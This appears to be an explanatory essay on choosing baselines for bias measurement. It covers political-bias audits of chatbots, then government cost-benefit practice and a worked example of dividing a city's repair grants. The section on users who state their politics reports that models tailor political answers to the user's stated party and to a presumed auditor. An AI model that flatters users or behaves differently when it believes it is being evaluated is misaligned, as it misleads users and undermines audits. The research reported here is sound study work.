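| OpenAI | GPT-5, 89% | GPT-5.5, 90% |

Some of Grok's striking fall may come from the test conditions. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge. Anthropic had also tested Grok 4 with xAI's standing instructions, and it warns that such instructions can make a noticeable difference.

GPT-5.5 could score 90% on Anthropic's test and still give one-sided answers to 80% of the Post's questions, because the two tests measure different behaviour. Anthropic's paired prompts mainly test whether a model will help each side when a user asks, while the Post's questions test which side it argues for when nobody has asked it to pick one.

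The results of paired tests also depend on which model judges them. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had three models from different developers grade the same pairs, and the share they called even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. Anthropic's judges agreed more closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Close agreement shows that models apply a rule consistently, but they could still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one disagreement, in which GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

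### Users who state their politics

Most tests leave out information about the user, which seems neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether it is. They gave six models survey questions that Democrats and Republicans had already answered, and measured how far each model's answers were from those of each party's supporters on each question. They then repeated the 500 questions that divided the parties most, adding a sentence about who was asking.

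| Who was asking | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A university researcher who audits AI | Within 5 points of the share with nobody stated |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models leaned left by default, and all six leaned right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel think the default prompt suggests a certain kind of user. When they asked the models to describe the likely user, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's explanation of its own answers can be wrong, but the result for the university researcher supports their view.

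They calculate that the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. Some of that difference is because the models started so close to the Democrats. A model at 77% can rise by at most 23 points but can fall by up to 77.

This behaviour is a fault under a rule that a chatbot must give every user the same answer, but it partly satisfies the kind of neutrality that Fisher and colleagues call reflective, in which a system matches each user's views. An average across all users would hide the difference between groups. If a model sides with Democrats on 90% of questions for Democratic users and 20% for Republican users, and the two groups are equal in size, its average is 55%, even though hardly any users receive balanced answers.

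*Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* argued in 2023 that a chatbot's political effects depend partly on how people use it and what they ask. An MIT study of 16 million answers about the 2024 US election similarly found that chatbots were sensitive to steering (Fortune, 2025). Cen, one of the researchers, suggests that developers avoid personalising political answers at first and let the user's follow-up questions shape the conversation. A tester can check for this sensitivity by running every question with no stated identity, with a left-wing identity and with a right-wing identity, then reporting all three results.

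### Questions in sixteen languages

The language of the prompt also affects which position a model presents as neutral. Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, they had the model write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They converted the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and fitted a formula that separates the passages for the position from those against it. They then used the formula to score each neutral passage from −1 (against) to +1 (for), and took the average score as the model's neutral point.

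Language and its interactions accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, compared with 12% for the choice of model and its interactions. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer can't fix the problem with one correction per language. The pattern was similar across models from nine developers, which suggests a buyer can't avoid it by switching supplier.

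These percentages describe only the systematic variation, which was 12% of the total. The other 88% was variation among the ten neutral passages in each combination, and came mostly from how the researchers worded the request. The results of a test that uses one wording per topic may therefore reflect the wording more than the model.

Some of the language effect may also come from the translations. Replacing one English-style connecting phrase with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.163 on average after correction for noise. Changing the language moved it by 0.284, and changing the model moved it by 0.085. Amayuelas and colleagues had only one translation of each phrase, so they can't say exactly how much a different translator would have reduced the 0.284.

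Their zero point works well for comparing a model with itself, because nobody has to define left and right, but it can't show where the model stands among voters. If a model writes a forceful case for immigration and a timid case against it, a passage halfway between the two may strike most readers as favourable to immigration. When the researchers graded the passages for and against each position in pairs, all 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change.

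### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues wanted to reduce forms of bias that a user can't notice in any one answer. In their main example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity when asked to criticise it, but declined a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered to criticise particular doctrines, laws and movements instead.

The test used two measures on 50 pairs of topics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. The first is whether the model's tone and framing are alike across a pair, and the second is how directly the model helps. A model can do well on the first by hedging about everything, or on the second by enthusiastically taking whichever side the user asks for, so each measure helps catch the strategy that works on the other.

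To create training data, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-slanted and a right-slanted answer on each topic. A judge then placed the trained model's own answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5. The reward was highest for a 3 and was multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but useless answer earned little or nothing. On other prompts, the model was rewarded for helpfulness alone.

| Model | Consistent tone | Helpfulness |
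|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

After training on only about 1,000 prompts, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored higher than every leading model that Phan and colleagues tested. The comparison somewhat favors it, because its training and the test cover the same 38 rhetorical techniques. Its improvement from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's pairs is better evidence, because those pairs use quite different prompts.

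Phan and colleagues call their second measure "helpfulness consistency", but it averages helpfulness over all the answers and doesn't compare the two sides. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both. With equal numbers of answers per side, the two sides' scores could differ by at most about 10 points if the average is 95.1%, but by up to 47 points if it is 76.3%. A tester who cares about equal treatment should report each side's score separately.

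The training target has a more basic weakness, which Phan and colleagues acknowledge. The zero point is halfway between two model-written answers. If the left-slanted answer is mild and the right-slanted one extreme, the halfway point will lean right, and training will teach the model to treat that point as balanced. The choice of pairs matters too. Obama and Reagan had different records, so a fair critic might criticise them in different ways and at different lengths.

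### Experts as the standard

Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asks experts to define how a chatbot should answer instead of looking for a political midpoint. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed people from journalism, intelligence, law and other fields, and turned their reasoning into written standards. A scorer first classifies the user's prompt, then applies the rule for that kind of prompt.

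If a user asks for the case for one side, it is neutral to give a one-sided answer but not to refuse. If a question contains a false premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting. If a user asks what the government should do, the model should present the positions without steering the user toward one. The standards also forbid treating weak claims as equal to well-supported ones, a practice that would have scored well under the Post's method.

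Two experts applied the standards independently, and their agreement score was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automated judge reproduced the experts' agreed verdicts fairly well, with a score of 0.86 out of 1. The experts agreed less on which way the non-neutral answers leaned, scoring 0.65, just below the minimum of 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues had set. People may therefore find it easier to agree that an answer is slanted than to agree on the direction.

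Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products and that a capable model can't replace expert guidance. Their evidence for the second claim comes from a comparison on judging the quality of sources, which they did not repeat for neutrality. They also accept that an equally qualified panel might have written different standards.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots' answers about elections failed Forum AI's test 90% of the time. An answer could fail on accuracy, bias or sources, and nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. An agency therefore can't tell from the 90% figure how many answers were politically slanted.

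### Choosing a zero point on a political scale

To report how far a model leans left or right, a tester has to choose a centre. Suppose a survey asks whether higher tariffs would leave most households worse off, and 80% of Democrats, 30% of Republicans, 58% of the country, 70% of people worldwide and 90% of economists answer yes. Yes counts as the left-leaning answer because more Democrats than Republicans give it. Suppose also that a model answers yes in 75% of trials.

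| Zero point | Share answering yes | The model's lean |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the two parties | 55% | 20 points left |
| National opinion | 58% | 17 points left |
| World opinion | 70% | 5 points left |
| Expert consensus | 90% | 15 points right |

The midpoint gives both parties equal weight, which suits an agency that serves governments of either party. But it moves when either party's views change. Levin notes that before Trump most Republicans were proud to cite the evidence against tariffs. If 60% of Republicans had answered yes then and Democrats had answered as they do now, the midpoint would have been 70%, and the same model would have been only 5 points left of it. An agency comparing the two results would correctly calculate a 15-point shift to the left, even though the model hadn't changed.

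National opinion counts people instead of parties, so it includes voters who support neither party. The Post implicitly used this baseline when it noted that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. It is unclear how a model should use the figure. A model that answered yes at random 58% of the time would match the country exactly, but it would give every user a confident answer with no mention of the other side. A tester who averages many answers can't distinguish this model from one that explains the disagreement each time.

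World opinion makes more sense as a baseline for a company that sells one model everywhere. Levin argues that some answers look left-wing only by American standards, since conservatives in most other English-speaking countries accept public health care. Someone would have to decide whether to count people or countries equally, and a US agency would have little reason to adopt either result. Training data can't stand in for world opinion because, according to Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom Schaul interviewed, the data tend to reflect the values of rich, educated, Western democracies.

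Expert consensus is the best zero point for the tariff question as worded, because the answer depends on evidence about prices and incomes. As with the carbon tax, it is a poor zero point for whether the country should have tariffs despite their economic effects. Andrew Hall, who worked on both the Stanford study and Forum AI's standards, told Schaul that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts.

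Phan and colleagues suggest that the zero point for questions of value could instead be the view of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that hears evidence and deliberates before making recommendations. Its members would be better informed than survey respondents and wouldn't have to settle on a midpoint between two parties. Assemblies are too slow and expensive to cover hundreds of topics, so researchers have simulated them with language models. A tester who used a simulated assembly would first need to check whether the simulated citizens leaned the same way as the models under test.

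## Defending and recording the choice

Anyone who chooses a baseline may have to defend it to people who would have done better under another one. "We had to choose something" is a poor defence when a different choice can change the result substantially. One tester found that 80% of the chatbot's answers were one-sided, while a second tester, who made a different choice, found 16%. A rule-writer can prepare by working through eight steps and recording the result of each.

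1. Name the outcomes the rule protects and the people it covers.
2. List the plausible baselines.
3. Work out the verdict under each baseline.
4. Find the choices that change the verdict.
5. Adopt one baseline and give a reason for it.
6. Set a tolerance in place of zero.
7. Decide when to revise the baseline, and on what evidence.
8. Decide who may contest the decision, and on what grounds.

Several of these steps have precedents in government cost-benefit analysis, where officials have long had to compare a proposed policy with something.

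### Baselines in government cost-benefit analysis

US federal agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. Under the 2003 version, now in force, an agency normally compares a proposed rule with a "no action" baseline, its best assessment of the world without the rule. That world may differ from the present one, because markets, other regulations and people's compliance with them may change anyway. If more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice would significantly affect the results, the agency should consider using several.

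The budget office replaced the 2003 version of Circular A-4 in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version recommended distributional weights, which count a dollar as worth more when it goes to a poorer household. Cordes (2026), a peer reviewer of the draft, recounts that the government rescinded the new version in January 2025 and went back to the 2003 text.

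Many analysts prefer a single baseline. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2010) told its economists that one well-defined baseline is usually enough and gives "a clear point of comparison". But the same passage describes the baseline first as the current state of the world and then as the world without the regulation. In the repair-grant city, the first is district N's 20% share last year, and the second is the 30% that officials would have given it this year by hand.

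Under the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), British officials compare each option with "business as usual", the outcome they would expect if current arrangements continued. This "does not mean doing nothing", because people and public bodies would still pursue their aims with the budgets they have. Officials should also report actual levels rather than set business as usual to zero. That is good advice for impact rules too. "N's share rises from 30% to 35%" is more informative than "five points up", because readers can see that both figures are well below N's 55% share of need.

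The UK government asks officials to assume 2°C of global warming if the period under assessment ends before 2040. If it ends later, they should consider at least two scenarios, one of 2°C and one of 4°C.

A baseline can also leave out decisions that an analysis should examine. Equitable Growth's *Cost-benefit analysis of U.S. tax regulations has failed* (2020) argues that official analyses of the regulations that followed the 2017 tax law largely ignored how the Treasury and the tax authority had used their discretion, because of the baseline those analyses used.

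The city can borrow these definitions, but it can't use cost-benefit analysis to decide how to divide the grants. Moving $10,000 from one district to another leaves the total unchanged because one loses what the other gains. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, whom Speck (2026) quotes in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, argue that the budget office's method gives little useful guidance on transfers because it ignores the distributional goals behind them. British officials must report who gains and who loses in a separate distributional analysis. Whittington, commenting on the 2023 draft of Circular A-4, pointed out that such an analysis needs a baseline for each affected group. The city therefore needs a baseline for every district, though N's figures are enough to show the method.

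### Working out the verdicts

Suppose the city decides to protect each district's share of the number of grants. While listing baselines, its analysts notice that "homes in greatest need" could mean all homes or only those whose owners live in them. N has many tenants, so it has 55% of the homes in greatest need under the first definition and 38% under the second. The analysts start with a tolerance of five percentage points and compare the 35% of grants that the system awards to N with each baseline.

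| Baseline | N's share | Award of 35% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's grants | 20% | 15 points above | Too high |
| Officials' awards by hand (estimate) | 30% | 5 points above | Passes |
| This year's applicants | 40% | 5 points below | Passes |
| Greatest need, owner-occupied homes | 38% | 3 points below | Passes |
| Greatest need, all homes | 55% | 20 points below | Too low |

Whether the system passes depends on the baseline and, if the city chooses need as the baseline, on whether rented homes count. Other choices do not change the result. For example, if removing duplicate applications lowers N's share of applicants from 40% to 39%, the system still passes, so the city does not need to settle how to treat duplicates.

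The analysts can also calculate what the UK government calls switching values, which show how far an assumption would have to change to reverse a conclusion. The award passes against the officials' estimate of 30%, but it would fail if the true figure were 29%, and nobody can estimate a hypothetical decision that precisely. The award's failure against need in all homes is much more secure, because it would pass only if N's true share were 40% or less, which would mean the inspectors were wrong by 15 points.

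This is a small version of a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run the same analysis under every combination of reasonable choices and report all the results. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied it to fairness. They trained 61,440 models on US census data to predict which low-income people had public health insurance, varying details such as how they grouped ages. They evaluated every model in 28 ways, which differed in whether they compared white people with everyone else or compared each racial group separately, whether they included certain small groups, and whether they used the full test data or one of six subsets.

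Every evaluation used the same fairness criterion, the larger of the gaps between groups in detection rate and false positive rate. It runs from 0 (no gap) to 1. For 94.5% of the models, the same model's highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. A model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 under the main evaluation but 0 under another. A developer could therefore make an unfair model look fair without changing the model or the criterion.

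Some of that spread is probably noise. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and a group that small can easily have a detection rate of 0% or 100% by chance. Simson and colleagues also included some choices they strongly discourage, such as leaving out small groups, to show the damage they can do. An organisation that wants to know how far its verdict depends on reasonable choices should remove the indefensible ones first. It can then test the rest thoroughly, because re-evaluating a finished model takes little computation.

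### Giving a reason for one baseline

If the city works out the verdict under each baseline before choosing one, it can pick the baseline that makes its system look best. It can guard against this by writing down the purpose of the grants before the analysts run the figures. If the figures are already public, it can at least check whether its reason for choosing a baseline would still hold if the results were different.

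If the council created the grants to make unsafe homes safe, it has a reason to use need as the baseline and to count rented homes, since tenants live in unsafe homes too. The council should also ask whether it would accept a 10% share for N if N had only 10% of the need. If it wouldn't, its real reason is something else, perhaps redress for years of neglect, and it should record that reason instead.

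One objection to publishing all five rows is that people will quote whichever one suits them. A councillor from another district will say that N is 15 points over, and N's councillor will say that it is 20 points short. A single baseline would avoid this, which is part of the EPA's case for having one.

But people can already quote the comparison they prefer, because last year's figures are public and anyone can count applicants. Publishing the whole table lets readers see which row somebody has quoted and what the others show. It also shows that N gets more than last year but less than its share of need, which all sides have to accept. The city can then specify that only one row decides whether the system complies. Simson and colleagues likewise recommend publishing the full results, and warn against using a multiverse analysis to search for the best score.

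This reply works less well for long lists, since few readers would check 28 rows. The city should include a baseline only if somebody has given a reason for it. It also shouldn't average the rows. Nobody has argued that N is owed 36.6%, the average of the five baselines, and adding a second version of last year's figures would change that average. Yet it makes an award of 35% look almost perfect. The UK government similarly advises officials against simple weighting and scoring, because these methods lack an objective basis and can make decisions less transparent.

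British officials who use distributional weights already have to show results with and without them, so that decision makers can see what difference the weights make. Under the government's formula, £100 for a group with half the national median income counts as about £246.

### Setting a tolerance

A tolerance of zero is rarely sensible, because nobody measures a baseline perfectly. Suppose two teams of inspectors examined the same homes and put N's share of need at 52% and 58%. A tolerance of less than three points would then penalize the system for the inspectors' disagreement.

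An analyst can check N's share of this year's grants by counting, but checking a rule about how the system treats applicants in general requires a statistical test, because one year's applicants are only a sample. The analyst usually assumes that the groups do not differ and looks for evidence that they do. This favours developers with little data, because a small sample seldom provides strong evidence of a difference.

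An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer. The analyst sets the largest acceptable difference, then must rule out anything larger in either direction. In the standard version, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie within that limit, which holds the chance of wrongly passing a system to about 5%.

Suppose the city had chosen to protect applicants' chances of success, with a tolerance of five points. This year's gap in success rates is 2.1 points against N, with a 90% interval from 5.2 points against N to 1.0 in its favour. The usual test would find no significant difference, but the system would fail the equivalence test, because the city can't rule out a gap of more than five points.

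A five-point tolerance is also generous when so few applicants succeed. If 10.8% of applicants elsewhere succeeded, as they did this year, the rule would allow N's rate to fall to 5.8%, little more than half as high. A two-point tolerance would protect N better but take far more data to check. Even if the system treated both groups identically, the city would need roughly 3,900 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap was under two points. A city with 1,000 applicants a year would have to pool several years of results or accept a looser rule.

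### Baselines that move

A tolerance limits the total change only if the baseline stays fixed. Suppose N's share may differ from the baseline by up to two percentage points each year. The table shows the range of shares the rule would allow, starting from 20%.

| Rule | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline stays at 20% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% |
| Baseline resets to the previous year's share | 18–22% | 10–30% | 0–40% |
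| Baseline resets, and the tolerance is a tenth of it | 18–22% | 12–32% | 7–52% |

If the baseline resets every year, N could lose all its grants within ten years, or double its share, and an auditor would correctly report compliance every time. The UK government normally assesses a regulation over ten years, so this drift could happen within the planned life of an ordinary rule.

Random changes would move N's share less. If it rose or fell by two points each year with equal chance, it would typically end up about six points from where it started after ten years. Large drift requires a steady push in one direction, which can happen if the city keeps retraining a model on the model's own past awards. AI developers face the same problem when they test each new version of a chatbot only against the previous one. With four releases a year, ten permitted shifts would take two and a half years.

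But a baseline that never changes goes out of date. Suppose inspectors counted 1,000 homes in greatest need, 550 of them in N. If the system awarded 300 grants over three years and N got 35% of them, 445 of the 700 homes still waiting would be in N, assuming no other homes fell into disrepair. N's share of the need would have risen from 55% to 64%, partly because the system had given it too little.

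The city should revise the baseline on a fixed date, using a new count of homes. Last year's awards should never be a reason to change it, because the rule is supposed to check them. The city should also keep the original figure in the record and report the total change from it, as well as the change since last year.

### Who should choose

Developers know most about what a system can measure, so they are well placed to calculate the results under each baseline. But they have a conflict of interest in choosing the baseline, because the results are used to judge their own work.

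Legislators have the authority to decide what people are owed, but they often leave out the baseline, and whoever writes the contract or the test then chooses it for them. In the UK government, ministers and other decision makers set the objectives, and officials have a duty to give them impartial advice on the options. The same division makes sense for baselines, as long as the decision makers actually choose one.

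Affected people often know what the records miss, such as tenants whose landlords refuse to apply for a grant. But asking them can be a formality. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) warns of "participation-washing", which would clearly include a single public meeting held after the council had made up its mind. The paper also argues that consultation has to fit its context. *Power to the People?* (2022) observes that AI projects vary widely in who takes part and how much influence they have. The city's record should therefore include whom it consulted and what it changed as a result.

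Users can reasonably choose a baseline if they bear the consequences themselves, as when someone switches to a chronological feed. The officials who run the city's grant system don't bear the consequences of its baseline, so they shouldn't choose it just because they are the system's users.

In the city, the analysts could prepare the table, a panel of owners and tenants from every district could add baselines or object to them, and the council could choose by a public vote. More people should be able to contest the decision than make it. Anyone should be able to dispute a figure at any time, for example because inspectors missed a street. Challenges to the choice of baseline can wait for the scheduled review, because otherwise the losing district would reopen the argument every year.

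### The city's decision

The council still has to raise N's share from last year's 20% to 55%. If it limited every change to ten points a year, N could have only 30% this year, and the city would have to take five grants away from N just to raise it to its fair share more gradually. Few people plan around one-off repair grants, so the council accepts the 35% the system already awards and applies the ten-point limit from next year. Its written decision might look like this.

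| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Protected outcome | Each district's share of the number of grants, for rented and owner-occupied homes |
| Baselines considered for N | Last year's grants, 20%; officials' awards by hand, 30%; applicants, 40%; need in owner-occupied homes, 38%; need in all homes, 55% |
| Verdicts on the current 35% | Too high against last year; too low against need in all homes; within five points of the others |
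| Choices that change the verdict | The baseline, and whether rented homes count towards need |
| Baseline adopted | Need in all homes, because the grants exist to make unsafe homes safe, whoever owns them |
| Timetable for N | 35% this year, 45% next year, 55% the year after |
| Tolerance | Three points either way, because inspectors' figures differ by about that much |
| Revision | After three years, using a new count of homes; past awards are not grounds for a change |
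| Challenges | To the figures, at any time, before the city's auditor; to the baseline, at the three-year review |
| Main objection | At 55%, 13.8% of N's applicants will succeed, against 7.5% elsewhere |

The council includes the main objection so that people in other districts can see that it knew what they would lose by the decision. It answers that the grants are for the worst homes, not for the districts that send in the most forms. This answer depends on how well the system finds those homes among N's applicants, which the auditor should check separately.

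An opponent will also notice that the first figure in the timetable is exactly what the system already awards, which makes the baseline look chosen to fit the result. The council can reply that the second figure is ten points higher, so the system will fail next year unless the developer changes it.
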